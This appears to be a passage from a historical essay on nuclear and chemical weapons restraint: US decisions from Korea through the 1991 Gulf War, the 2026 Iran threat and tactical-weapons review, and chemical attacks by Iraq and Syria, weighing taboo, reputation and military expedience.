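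The Joint Chiefs gave mostly military reasons for holding back. The United States had owned only 250 bombs in 1949 and might need them in Europe. The chiefs saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that if they used a bomb there and it failed to decide the battle, the weapon would no longer deter anyone elsewhere. They worried less about retaliation. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949 but could do little to threaten the United States, and American leaders agreed that the Soviets would not yet risk a world war. The refusal was conditional. In April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, received authority to answer a major Chinese air attack from outside Korea with an atomic strike.

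Diplomats had a different objection. In November 1950 an official in the State Department's Far East bureau wrote that atomic and conventional bombing might achieve the same military results, but that the world saw the atomic bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Later that month Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was actively considering using it. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington, and officials from poorer countries suggested that Americans were willing to use such methods on Asians but not on Europeans.

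Truman recalled that he could not bring himself to "order the slaughter of 25,000,000" people. After the biggest conventional bomb barely scarred a large dam on the Yalu River, the air force chief reported that only a nuclear weapon could break it. Truman refused, according to Dean Rusk, then a State Department official. Politicians tend to remember their own scruples, so the complaints of men who lost the argument for using nuclear weapons are better evidence. Nichols found the Joint Chiefs "lukewarm" and knew that many Americans opposed his thinking "for idealistic, moral, or other reasons". Gavin thought there had been good nuclear targets in the summer of 1950 but that the government lacked the "moral courage" to attack them.

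Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, wanted to end the bomb's special status. The arsenal had grown to 1,187 weapons, including smaller, tactical ones for use on the battlefield. His National Security Council discussed nuclear use seven times that spring. Eisenhower suggested the area around Kaesong as a target and told his skeptical military advisers that the bomb was "simply another weapon in our arsenal". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting nuclear weapons apart, and he wanted to break down "this false distinction". On 31 March the two men agreed that they would somehow have to destroy what the minutes call the "tabu".

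At the same meeting Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb", a clause the government kept classified until 1996. He had no reason to exaggerate this obstacle, because he resented it and was speaking in private to a president who agreed with him. His remark is about as good as evidence for reputation costs (C in the inequality) gets, but it shows no sign that he was himself averse to using the bomb.

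Concern about reputation did not stop the planning. On 20 May General Collins outlined an operation in which American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and then hit them with atomic weapons. Eight years earlier the Americans had refrained from gassing Japanese caves, but they were now prepared to use both gas and atomic weapons in one attack. The council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, including atomic weapons, in case the peace talks failed. The war ended a few weeks later when the Chinese accepted terms, for reasons that historians still dispute. Tannenwald concedes that this was partly luck, but argues that the emerging taboo had prevented a casual use of the bomb and given the talks more time. That time may have mattered, but nobody knows what Eisenhower would have done if the Chinese had held out for another year.

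### Indochina and the Taiwan Strait

In the spring of 1954 Vietnamese communist forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. A Pentagon study group concluded that three tactical atomic weapons would be enough to break the siege, and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was willing to pursue the idea. Neither the besiegers nor China, which had no nuclear weapons until 1964, could retaliate in kind. Eisenhower would not intervene even with conventional bombers unless Congress and the allies agreed. Britain refused, and both the conventional and nuclear proposals lapsed.

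Eisenhower's biographer Stephen Ambrose quoted him as telling an aide "You boys must be crazy" and adding that the United States could not use those awful things on Asians twice in ten years. The quotation would be excellent evidence that Eisenhower was averse to using nuclear weapons, but it comes from interviews, and other writers have since questioned how extensive those interviews were.

China shelled islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan in 1954 and again in 1958. During the first crisis, Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use tactical nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". During the second, General Nathan Twining, Radford's successor, wanted to be ready to attack Chinese airfields with small nuclear weapons and, if that failed, targets as far north as Shanghai. He expected nuclear retaliation against Taiwan and possibly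 Okinawa, and thought the United States should accept this if it wanted to defend the islands. Eisenhower insisted on starting with conventional weapons. American ships helped the Nationalists get supplies through, and the crisis passed.

Fear of retaliation explains little about these debates. The United States held back at Dien Bien Phu even though it had almost no retaliation to fear. In 1958 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs expected retaliation and was still prepared to use nuclear weapons. Dulles repeatedly raised public opinion in both crises. In 1958 Eisenhower told him that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed their policy of answering even local attacks with nuclear weapons.

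Governments helped shape that opinion. In 1948 a United Nations commission put atomic weapons in the same category as lethal chemical and biological ones, under the name "weapons of mass destruction". American officials had drafted the underlying language, though its author, Vannevar Bush, said he was thinking mainly of biological weapons. In 1950 a Soviet-backed petition to ban the bomb collected 500 million signatures, while the Soviet Union was building its own bombs. Tannenwald calls such campaigns "normative power politics", in which a state tries to make its rival's weapons illegitimate. The Soviet campaign was cynical, but it appealed to people who sincerely feared the bomb, and it helped make using the bomb a risk to America's reputation, as Dulles complained.

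### Vietnam

Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had advisers who objected to nuclear weapons from the start. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he privately advised both presidents never to use them first, and that both agreed. Rusk, by then secretary of state, later wrote that he would not have taken part in a first strike, except possibly against a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. Official policy meanwhile relied on the threat of first use.

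During the Vietnam War, the armed forces and a few weapons scientists pressed for nuclear options. In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs advised that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese intervention. The United States had plenty of warheads by then. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later thought that small weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war actually caused. He recalled that fear of nuclear retaliation by Moscow or Beijing mattered "very little, if at all".

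American leaders feared a wider war with China, which might have forced them to choose between defeat and nuclear use. The armed forces thought this less likely than the civilians did. In February 1965 George Ball, the undersecretary of state, warned Johnson that using nuclear weapons against China would probably bring in the Soviet Union and would expose the United States to the charge that it used them only on "non-whites". It is impossible to tell how much weight Johnson gave to the risk of retaliation and how much to the damage to the country's reputation.

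In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. Each would use a small nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives at the target. In one version the target would suffer only conventional effects, and in another the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. The planners found the ideas technically interesting but rejected them all. Cohen concluded that the "political taboo" was on setting off any nuclear explosion in anger, regardless of the type of explosive or its location. The planners may have been protecting a firebreak, a clear line between conventional and nuclear war, rather than expressing a moral belief. Either way, they kept applying a rule against nuclear use after Cohen had removed most of the harm that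 might have justified it.

A study by JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon, made the military case against using nuclear weapons in the Vietnam War. Freeman Dyson, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright finished *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* in March 1967, and it stayed secret for decades. They argued that the enemy offered few concentrated targets and could repair or go around blocked trails. They estimated that a nuclear version of the bombing campaign against North Vietnam would take about 3,000 weapons a year. They also warned that if the Soviet Union or China supplied the guerrillas with nuclear weapons, the large, crowded American bases would be much better targets than any on the enemy's side.

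Taken alone, this is evidence for expedience. But Dyson later said that he and his colleagues wrote the study after hearing that a senior officer had suggested throwing in a nuclear weapon once in a while to keep the other side guessing. This alarmed them, and they presumably chose the arguments most likely to persuade the Pentagon. People with a strong aversion to using nuclear weapons can therefore write a document that mentions only military drawbacks. Churchill's chiefs of staff similarly left morality out of their papers on gas because he had asked them to.

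The last serious episode under Johnson was the siege of the marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options, at the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Washington soon shut it down for fear of a leak, but rumors spread and caused a public outcry. Johnson repeatedly asked his generals to confirm that they could hold the base with conventional forces, because he did not want to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and evidently thought he might have to. Only a few months earlier, a White House aide had listed nuclear weapons as the last of seven ways to speed up the war and called the option "virtually unthinkable".

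Richard Nixon had fewer inhibitions about using nuclear weapons. In the fall of 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few associates prepared Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam. It included bombing dikes, mining harbors and destroying the main passes on the enemy's supply route, possibly with nuclear weapons. A separate, more secret study examined nuclear attacks on the railways from China. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis, but Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, remembered Kissinger lobbying for nuclear use.

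Nixon canceled Duck Hook after huge antiwar protests that October. Haldeman had apparently opposed using nuclear weapons mainly because Nixon might then lose the 1972 election. Tannenwald sees little reason to think that Nixon would have refrained if he could have used them secretly, the way he bombed Cambodia. If she is right, Nixon's aversion (M) was close to zero, and he held back because everyone would have known about a nuclear explosion within hours.

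### Iraq, 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States prepared to fight the world's fourth-largest army. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was no longer likely to intervene. A few commentators called for using small nuclear weapons, but no senior official is known to have done so. Agencies studied nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack, though political leaders never debated it.

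When Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, asked about nuclear options in October 1990, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." In his memoir, Powell adds that he had a few officers study the options anyway. They found that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single armored division spread out in the desert. Powell showed Cheney the result and had the study destroyed. The finding weakens Tannenwald's claim that the desert suited small nuclear weapons. The episode also shows that rejecting an option can leave little written record, even after someone has studied whether it would work.

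President George H. W. Bush decided in December not to use nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. The government kept this secret and let Saddam Hussein believe the opposite, which may have influenced Iraq's decision not to use gas. Bush's decision is hard to explain by retaliation or expedience alone, because he ruled out a nuclear reply to a chemical attack before knowing how bad such an attack might be. John Sununu, his conservative chief of staff, reportedly said of tactical nuclear weapons, "we just don't do things like that." A senior army planner gave a more practical reason: "You lose the moral high ground if you use one of those stupid things."

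### Taboo, reputation or unsuitable weapons

Tannenwald chose Korea, Vietnam and Iraq because she thinks fear of nuclear retaliation could not have decided the outcome there. She compares the remaining explanations by looking at how officials argued. She finds that they discussed targets, stockpiles and escalation, but also appealed to a norm against nuclear use, at first mostly because breaking it would be politically damaging and later because they believed using the weapon would be wrong. The few officials with doubts in 1945 had to justify them, but by 1965 the burden of proof had shifted so far that Cohen had to justify even raising the subject of nuclear use.

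Her three effects of norms appear at different times. The regulative effect is clearest in 1953, when Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to use the bomb but felt constrained by other people's beliefs. Sununu's remark illustrates the constitutive effect, because by 1991 he saw not using nuclear weapons as part of what the United States was. The permissive effect appeared in the Gulf War that year. The coalition dropped about 250,000 tons of conventional bombs in 43 days and wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems. Large numbers of civilians then died of disease and lack of food and medical care. The coalition also used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. Officials said they could do equivalent damage without the moral drawback of using nuclear weapons.

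Paul can accept most of these facts and still deny that they establish a taboo, since American presidents also approved nuclear contingency plans for China, allowed a field commander to order a nuclear strike under certain conditions, and sent ships carrying nuclear weapons to the Persian Gulf. The reasons they gave for not using nuclear weapons were often about reputation, such as what Attlee would say, what Asians would conclude, or whether the coalition against Iraq would break up. Concern for reputation explains the restraint of Dulles and Nixon without attributing to them beliefs they did not have. Preczewski's *Normative Factors in U.S. Nuclear Policy* suggests a way to reconcile the plans with the restraint. It concludes that norms affect policies on possessing nuclear weapons, but not necessarily in the same way as they affect use.

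Concern for reputation explains McNamara's and Rusk's opposition to first use less well. Both objected in private, against their government's official policy, which would have gained them no prestige. But they gave their fullest accounts long after a disastrous war, when they had reason to present themselves as restrained. McNamara even insisted in 1997 that world opinion had "nothing whatever to do with" the decision, which Tannenwald finds implausible. A note from November 1964, in which McNamara says he could not imagine a case for considering nuclear weapons, is better evidence because it dates from the time.

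Materialists, who think that weapons and interests explain the outcome, reply that no norm is needed to explain why a government does not use a scarce or clumsy weapon. In 1950 bombs were few, hardly any American troops had trained for nuclear war, and only B-29s flying from Japan or Okinawa could deliver the bombs. Trial runs in the fall of 1951 confirmed how hard it was to find massed enemy troops in time to hit them. The JASON report supports the same argument for Vietnam, and Powell's vanished study supports it for Iraq. By 1991 American conventional weapons were also good enough that the benefit of a nuclear weapon (B) must have been small.

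Tannenwald answers that the norm produced some of these facts. Truman disliked nuclear weapons and was slow to have the armed forces prepare to use them on battlefields, so the forces were not ready to do so in Korea. Whether officers saw plenty of targets or none also depended on whether they wanted to use the bomb. Hardly anyone said that there were excellent targets but that the United States should not bomb them. This is a fair point about the officers, but it weakens both sides' evidence, since MacArthur's estimate of the targets is no more trustworthy than that of the Joint Chiefs.

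The documents support different explanations in different years. For 1950 they support the materialist explanation at least as well as any other, although Truman's aversion seems to have been real. For 1953 they support Paul's, because the two most powerful men in the room wanted to use the bomb and named world opinion as the obstacle. Tannenwald's is more convincing for the Kennedy and Johnson years, because the civilians in charge treated the subject as closed even as the armed forces kept raising it and the war went badly. Nixon's records again point to concern for reputation. Every explanation predicts restraint in 1991, so the outcome does little to show which is right, though officials' language had clearly changed since Eisenhower compared the bomb to a bullet.

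Tannenwald acknowledges that a democracy open to domestic opinion may be an unusually easy case for norms. American leaders' aversion to nuclear use also varied sharply from one administration to the next. It changed when Eisenhower succeeded Truman and when Nixon succeeded Johnson, without any corresponding change in public revulsion at the bomb. Leaders who had internalized the aversion did not automatically pass it on to their successors, and when it was missing, restraint depended on C.

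### The threat to Iran and the secret nuclear review

On 28 February 2026 Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, and American forces joined in the bombing. On 7 April President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization" if it did not meet his demands. Frank von Hippel, a physicist, and Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, called this "a barely veiled threat of a massive nuclear attack on Iran's cities". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published their analysis on 18 April, and nuclear-news reposted it as *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026).

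Reading the April 2026 threat as nuclear is an inference, and the Gulf War shows how much of a country's basic services an air force can destroy with conventional bombs. But a president with sole authority over thousands of nuclear weapons can expect people to consider that reading. No nuclear attack followed, but this is ambiguous evidence about the taboo because threats can be bluffs. Bush's government made veiled nuclear threats in 1991 after privately deciding not to carry them out, and no comparable record of the private discussions in April 2026 is public. Von Hippel and Mousavian read the 2026 threat as reversing a trend that Tannenwald had identified, in which American nuclear threats were becoming vaguer and subtler. The threat was also aimed at a country without nuclear weapons.

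Von Hippel and Mousavian were most concerned about what Iran would learn from the threat. They argued that any country facing such a threat would want its own nuclear deterrent. In 2003 Iran's supreme leader had published an edict declaring weapons of mass destruction religiously forbidden, though scholars debate how much force it had. American intelligence agencies judged that Iran stopped its weapons program that year and had not resumed it. By the time von Hippel and Mousavian wrote, Iran had responded to the attacks on its nuclear sites by blocking international inspectors.

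The Pentagon had meanwhile announced a review of nuclear strategy in March. That month Robert Kadlec, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the arsenal's role toward China was "not to fight and win a nuclear war" but to deter China from using or exploiting its own weapons (quoted in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, Arms Control Today). On 5 August, however, Gordon Lubold and Dan De Luce of NBC News cited five sources who said the Pentagon's policy chief was drafting a classified strategy that stressed the possible use of shorter-range tactical weapons in a regional war with China or Russia (Carnegie Endowment, *Proliferation News*, 6 August 2026).

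The policy chief, Elbridge Colby, spoke in Omaha the same day. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), he feared a conventional war with local nuclear use more than a mass attack on the United States, and wanted more "rational nuclear options" for that case. He reasoned that a president offered only catastrophic options would probably refuse to use any of them, as Liang (2026) reported in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. Gavin had made much the same argument after Korea, when he blamed the lack of tactical weapons. In terms of the inequality, Colby wants a weapon with a higher B, because it suits limited aims, and a lower R, because the enemy might answer it with restraint.

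Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said that declared policy had not changed. It already allowed nuclear first use in extreme circumstances, in response to non-nuclear strategic attacks. Correll argued that more launchers would make adversaries less willing to use nuclear weapons. In a September statement to the Senate, published by Klippenstein (2026) in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, Colby described the aim as deterring or responding to "a nuclear contingency". Both explanations fit a strategy of retaliation, but Liang notes that a 2022 report by Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defense industry. Liang also notes that neither official made clear whether the new weapons were for starting a nuclear exchange or replying to one.

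The Arms Control Association (2026) called the planned changes a stark shift toward tactical nuclear warfighting, but said they might help avoid a race in long-range weapons. Joe Cirincione, a critic of nuclear buildups, argued in the Bulletin on 11 September that the review would revive the battlefield weapons of the 1950s and erase the divide between conventional and nuclear forces (reposted as nuclear-news, *Pentagon’s secret plan*, 2026). The United States has cut its tactical weapons by about 90 percent, to roughly 200, since the first President Bush began withdrawing them in 1991. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would authorize new air- and ground-launched ones.

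If Cohen judged his audience correctly in 1965, officials objected to any nuclear explosion in war, so smaller and more precise weapons should do little to weaken their restraint. Such weapons could weaken it a great deal, however, if it has depended on a lack of proportionate options. Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, evidently feared this and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop the plans immediately. Wilkins (2026) reported their request in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* on 25 November. The law requires the government to give Congress a summary of any change to the president's guidance on nuclear use 60 days before the change takes effect, but the Pentagon does not intend to publish the review itself. Colby defended the secrecy by citing NSC 68, the 1950 strategy paper on containing the Soviet Union, which stayed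 classified until the 1970s.

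## Iraq and Syria: chemical weapons used, withheld and used again

A government can try to hide its use of poison gas in a way that Nixon could not have hidden a nuclear explosion, because the victims are often in places that no outside investigator can reach and there is usually an enemy to blame. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Syria under Bashar al-Assad both used gas for years while denying it. In 1991, however, Iraq did not use gas against the strongest enemy it ever faced. Neither government showed much aversion to gas, so their choices are good evidence of what besides aversion can restrain an actor.

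### Iran and the Kurds

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 and was on the defensive within two years. Iran attacked with waves of lightly equipped infantry, many of them volunteers without masks. Iraq used mustard gas on them from 1983 and tabun from 1984, becoming the first country to use a nerve agent in battle. Gas killed or injured tens of thousands of Iranians.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, judged that Saddam believed chemical weapons had halted Iranian ground offensives, according to findings quoted in emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009). Iran had no chemical weapons to retaliate with at first, but it started its own program later in the war. A Wilson Center article on captured Iraqi records describes the continuing debate among historians over whether Iran used any gas.

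Iraq publicly denied using chemical weapons but also made veiled threats to use them. In February 1984 an Iraqi military spokesman warned the Iranian invaders that there was an insecticide for every harmful insect. The following month, specialists sent by the United Nations confirmed that mustard gas and tabun had been used on Iranian soldiers, and Iraq denied using them. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, did not admit that Iraq had used gas until July 1988, when the war had turned in its favor, and he said that Iran had used it first.

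Other governments knew that Iraq was using chemical weapons. In March 1984 the State Department publicly accused Iraq of using them, but in November the United States restored full diplomatic relations with Iraq. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that the US government knew at the time about Iraq's repeated chemical attacks on Iranians and Kurds. The journalists Shane Harris and Matthew Aid reported in 2013 that American officers had given Iraq intelligence on Iranian positions in 1988, knowing that Iraq would probably use gas against them. Most members of the Security Council feared an Iranian victory more than Iraq's gas attacks. The Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in 1984 but did not name Iraq as the user until 1986, and it never imposed a penalty.

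By then Iraq was also gassing its own citizens, starting with Kurdish villages in April 1987, during a campaign that Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid led against Kurdish rebels. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft bombed Halabja, a Kurdish town that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken. The gas killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people, most of them civilians. In a recording that Human Rights Watch later published, al-Majid told party officials that he would kill the Kurds with chemical weapons and asked, "Who is going to say anything? The international community?"

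Al-Majid had considered the reputation cost (C in the inequality) and dismissed it as negligible, and he was nearly right. American officials suggested that Iran might share the blame for Halabja. In September 1988 the Senate voted for sanctions on Iraq, but the Reagan administration opposed the bill and it never became law. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol without naming Iraq, whose attacks had prompted the meeting.

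### Why Iraq withheld gas in 1991

By January 1991 the American-led coalition was ready to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had large chemical stocks and a record of using them, as Foreign Policy's *New information reveals why Saddam Hussein never used chemical weapons* (2013) points out. In April 1990 Saddam had threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq. Yet Iraq used no gas against coalition troops, and the roughly forty missiles it fired at Israel carried conventional explosives.

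Many Americans credited a US warning for Iraq's decision not to use chemical weapons in the 1991 war. On 9 January 1991 James Baker, the secretary of state, met Aziz in Geneva with a letter from President Bush to Saddam. The letter, quoted in The Peninsula, warned Iraq against using chemical or biological weapons and against destroying Kuwait's oil fields. Baker added in person that if Iraq used such weapons, the American people would demand vengeance and their government had the means to exact it. He neither mentioned nuclear weapons nor ruled them out.

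Several Iraqis later said that fear of the American response was one reason Iraq had not used chemical weapons. Isegoria's *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War* quotes an article reporting that, according to Baker, Saddam recalled the Geneva warning when interrogators asked him why he had held back. Aziz told American television in 1996 that using gas would not have been wise "in such kind of war, with such an enemy". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that captured senior officers all denied any intention to use chemicals, and that most thought Saddam had expected an unacceptable response from Bush. As prisoners, the officers had an obvious reason to deny such an intention, but less reason to attribute Iraq's restraint to fear.

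The letter alone may not explain why Iraq withheld its chemical weapons. In it, Bush threatened the same penalty for destroying the oil fields, yet Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. Either Saddam thought Bush would carry out only the threat about gas, or something besides the letter held him back.

Saddam Hussein's recorded words suggest that he was saving the weapons. About a month before the invasion of Kuwait, he told his advisers that the Americans, the British and Israel would use atomic weapons against him if the going got hard. He said he had only chemical and biological weapons, "and I shall have to use them", according to The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* (2017). United Nations inspectors reported in 1995 that Iraq had given its missile forces advance authority to fire chemical and biological warheads if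 a nuclear attack hit Baghdad. No such attack came, and the coalition stopped well short of the capital. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam concluded his unused weapons had kept the coalition out. If he thought this way, using gas on the troops in Kuwait would have given up his protection against a worse outcome.

The US government, meanwhile, believed that its threats had deterred Saddam, although Bush had privately decided not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons. Both governments may have been right. Whether or not Saddam feared a nuclear attack, he may have feared an American march on Baghdad, which Bush could have ordered.

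Iraq's decision not to use chemical weapons on Israel needs a separate explanation, because Saddam wanted to draw Israel into the war and split the Arab members from the coalition. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tested a range of hypotheses against captured Iraqi records and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role. A contributor to the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* argued instead that deterrence had succeeded, but through several factors rather than any single policy.

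Iraq had usable chemical weapons within reach of the front in 1991, but apparently nobody ordered the divisions to collect them. According to FAS, investigators found no chemical shells among the munitions captured in the war zone, and officers said that their divisions had received none. But the American military admitted in 1996 that its troops had unknowingly blown up rockets filled with nerve agent at Khamisiyah, in southern Iraq, just after the war. The Washington Institute's account also records that Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programs, told Saddam in January 1991 that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready for use. This is weaker evidence, since a subordinate might well have told Saddam that whether or not it was true.

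The benefit (B) was also lower than it had been against Iran, because coalition soldiers had masks and protective suits, they moved fast, and the ground war lasted only 100 hours. Saddam gave his American interrogators a different reason for not using gas. He asked, "What would the world have thought of us?" and said that using it would have discredited Iraq's supporters. This concern is odd coming from the man responsible for Halabja, but it is possible, because most governments had wanted to overlook Iraq's use of gas in 1988 and most of them were at war with him by 1991.

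Saddam's use of gas soon after the ceasefire rules out any moral change of heart. Within days, Shia rebels rose against him in southern Iraq, and the Iraq Survey Group reported that his forces dropped sarin, another nerve agent, on them from helicopters. According to the same investigation, his officials had preferred sarin to mustard gas partly because outsiders would have detected mustard more easily. The rebels could not retaliate, and the coalition troops, who could have, did not react even though they were only a short drive away. As with Japan in 1940 and 1941, the same leadership used gas on one enemy and withheld it from another at nearly the same time, and the main difference was the enemy's ability to retaliate.

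After his capture in 2003, Saddam told the FBI, "By God if I had such weapons I would have used them" against the United States, HeraldNet's *FBI notes* reported. This could be bravado, since he had such weapons in 1991 and did not use them. It is also consistent with saving them for a threat to his rule, such as the 2003 invasion, though by then Iraq no longer had a militarily significant stock.

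### Ghouta and the disarmament deal

Syria had built its arsenal mainly to offset Israel's military superiority. In July 2012, more than a year into the civil war, a foreign ministry spokesman said that Syria would use chemical weapons only against foreign attackers and never on Syrians. Assad's government went on to use them on Syrians, but never in response to Israel's many bombings of targets in Syria during the war.

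President Barack Obama said in August 2012 that moving or using chemical weapons would cross "a red line" and change his calculus about intervening. Reports of small attacks followed within months. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) gives an estimate of 1,400 deaths, though other counts are lower. A United Nations team already in the city to investigate earlier allegations confirmed that the weapon was sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to name the attacker. Assad blamed the rebels. Another United Nations inquiry found in 2014 that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile.

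Obama prepared airstrikes, then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse after the British parliament voted against taking part. Russia proposed an alternative, and on 14 September the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed in Geneva on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. It was under pressure from both powers and wanted to avoid airstrikes, as Arab News reports in *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Two weeks later the Security Council unanimously ordered the destruction of the program, according to Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2026).

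The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague that polices the convention, was responsible for the work. Ahmet Üzümcü, who then led it, wanted the OPCW to be in charge with United Nations support, while the United Nations wanted the reverse. They ended up running the mission jointly, and more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into its fund, as Uzumcu (2024) recalled. Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014, and an American ship and commercial plants in several countries finished destroying them by early 2016. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

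The threat of force had therefore removed a chemical arsenal of 1,300 tons from a government fighting for survival. The weapons could have killed a great many Syrians, and they were a tempting target for the Islamic State, the jihadist group that was about to overrun much of the country. But the deal covered only what Assad chose to declare, and the pressure on him fell once the declared weapons had been shipped out.

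### Chlorine, and then sarin again

In April 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left Syria, helicopters began dropping chlorine on rebel-held villages in the north. The Germans had released chlorine at Ypres, but it is also a common industrial chemical that cities use to purify water, so no treaty could sensibly demand that Syria give up all of it.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone intends it for a forbidden use. In 2020 the OPCW's governing council accordingly told Syria to declare any chlorine "not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention", a phrase that OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) repeats. The double negative is legally precise, but an inspector cannot tell from a cylinder of chlorine what its owner meant to do with it, whereas a cylinder of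 sarin has no innocent explanation.

*Nowhere to Hide* (2019), by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, gives the fullest public count of chemical attacks during the war. Schneider and Lütkefend found credible evidence of at least 336 attacks and attributed 98 percent to Assad's forces and their allies and the rest to the Islamic State. About nine in ten came after Ghouta. Their count relied on open sources and witness networks, so it included many small attacks that no official team had investigated.

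Official investigators confirmed far fewer attacks, because they needed samples, witnesses and access. Until 2015 they had no mandate to name those responsible. That year the Security Council set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the United Nations and the OPCW, to do so. In 2017 the mechanism blamed Damascus for a sarin attack, and Russia then vetoed its renewal. The convention's members voted in June 2018 to give the OPCW the power to assign blame, and it formed an Investigation and Identification Team. By early 2024 the mechanism and the team had assigned responsibility for twelve attacks.

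| Date | Place | Agent | Attributed to | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes | Chlorine | Government | Joint Mechanism |
| 16 March 2015 | Sarmin | Chlorine | Government | Joint Mechanism |
| 16 March 2015 | Qmenas | Probably chlorine | Government | Joint Mechanism |
| 21 August 2015 | Marea | Mustard | Islamic State | Joint Mechanism |
| 1 September 2015 | Marea | Mustard | Islamic State | OPCW team |
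| September 2016 | Um Hawsh | Mustard | Islamic State | Joint Mechanism |
| 24 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Government | OPCW team |
| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Chlorine | Government | OPCW team |
| 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Government | OPCW team |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | Sarin | Government | Joint Mechanism |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | Government | OPCW team |
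| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | Government | OPCW team |

Ghouta is missing from the table because neither body had reported on it. The table is also a poor guide to how common each gas was, since investigators prioritized the attacks that caused the most alarm.

Assad seems to have switched to chlorine because other governments treated it less severely than sarin. It was less deadly, but it frightened people out of districts the army was trying to empty, and it brought less risk of punishment. Obama said in May 2015 that chlorine "historically, has not been listed as a chemical weapon", though he added that using it this way could still count as prohibited. Two months earlier, the Security Council had condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon without naming a culprit. No Western government bombed Syria over a chlorine attack in those years.

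Assad's government kept using gas but switched from sarin to chlorine, which carried less stigma and was easier to explain away. One would expect this from an actor restrained only by reputation and fear of punishment. If Assad had cared about the reason for the rule, that people should not choke to death on poison, he would have found chlorine as unacceptable as sarin.

The return to sarin in 2017 is harder to explain. The first sarin attack on Ltamenah came several days before American officials said publicly, at the end of March, that removing Assad was no longer their priority, so those remarks cannot explain it, although some observers thought they had encouraged him. His commanders may have concluded from three years of unpunished chlorine attacks that the whole prohibition was weak. They may also have thought nobody would notice, and the world did pay little attention to Ltamenah until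 investigators went back to it later.

Khan Shaykhun was different because pictures of dying children reached the outside world within hours. President Trump ordered a strike of 59 cruise missiles on a Syrian air base. A year later, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after a chlorine attack on Douma. Western leaders evidently cared more about gruesome pictures and a large death toll than about which chemical was used. Reports of gas attacks became rare afterwards. The strikes may have deterred Assad, but by then his army had also retaken most of the areas around Damascus and needed gas less.

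### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

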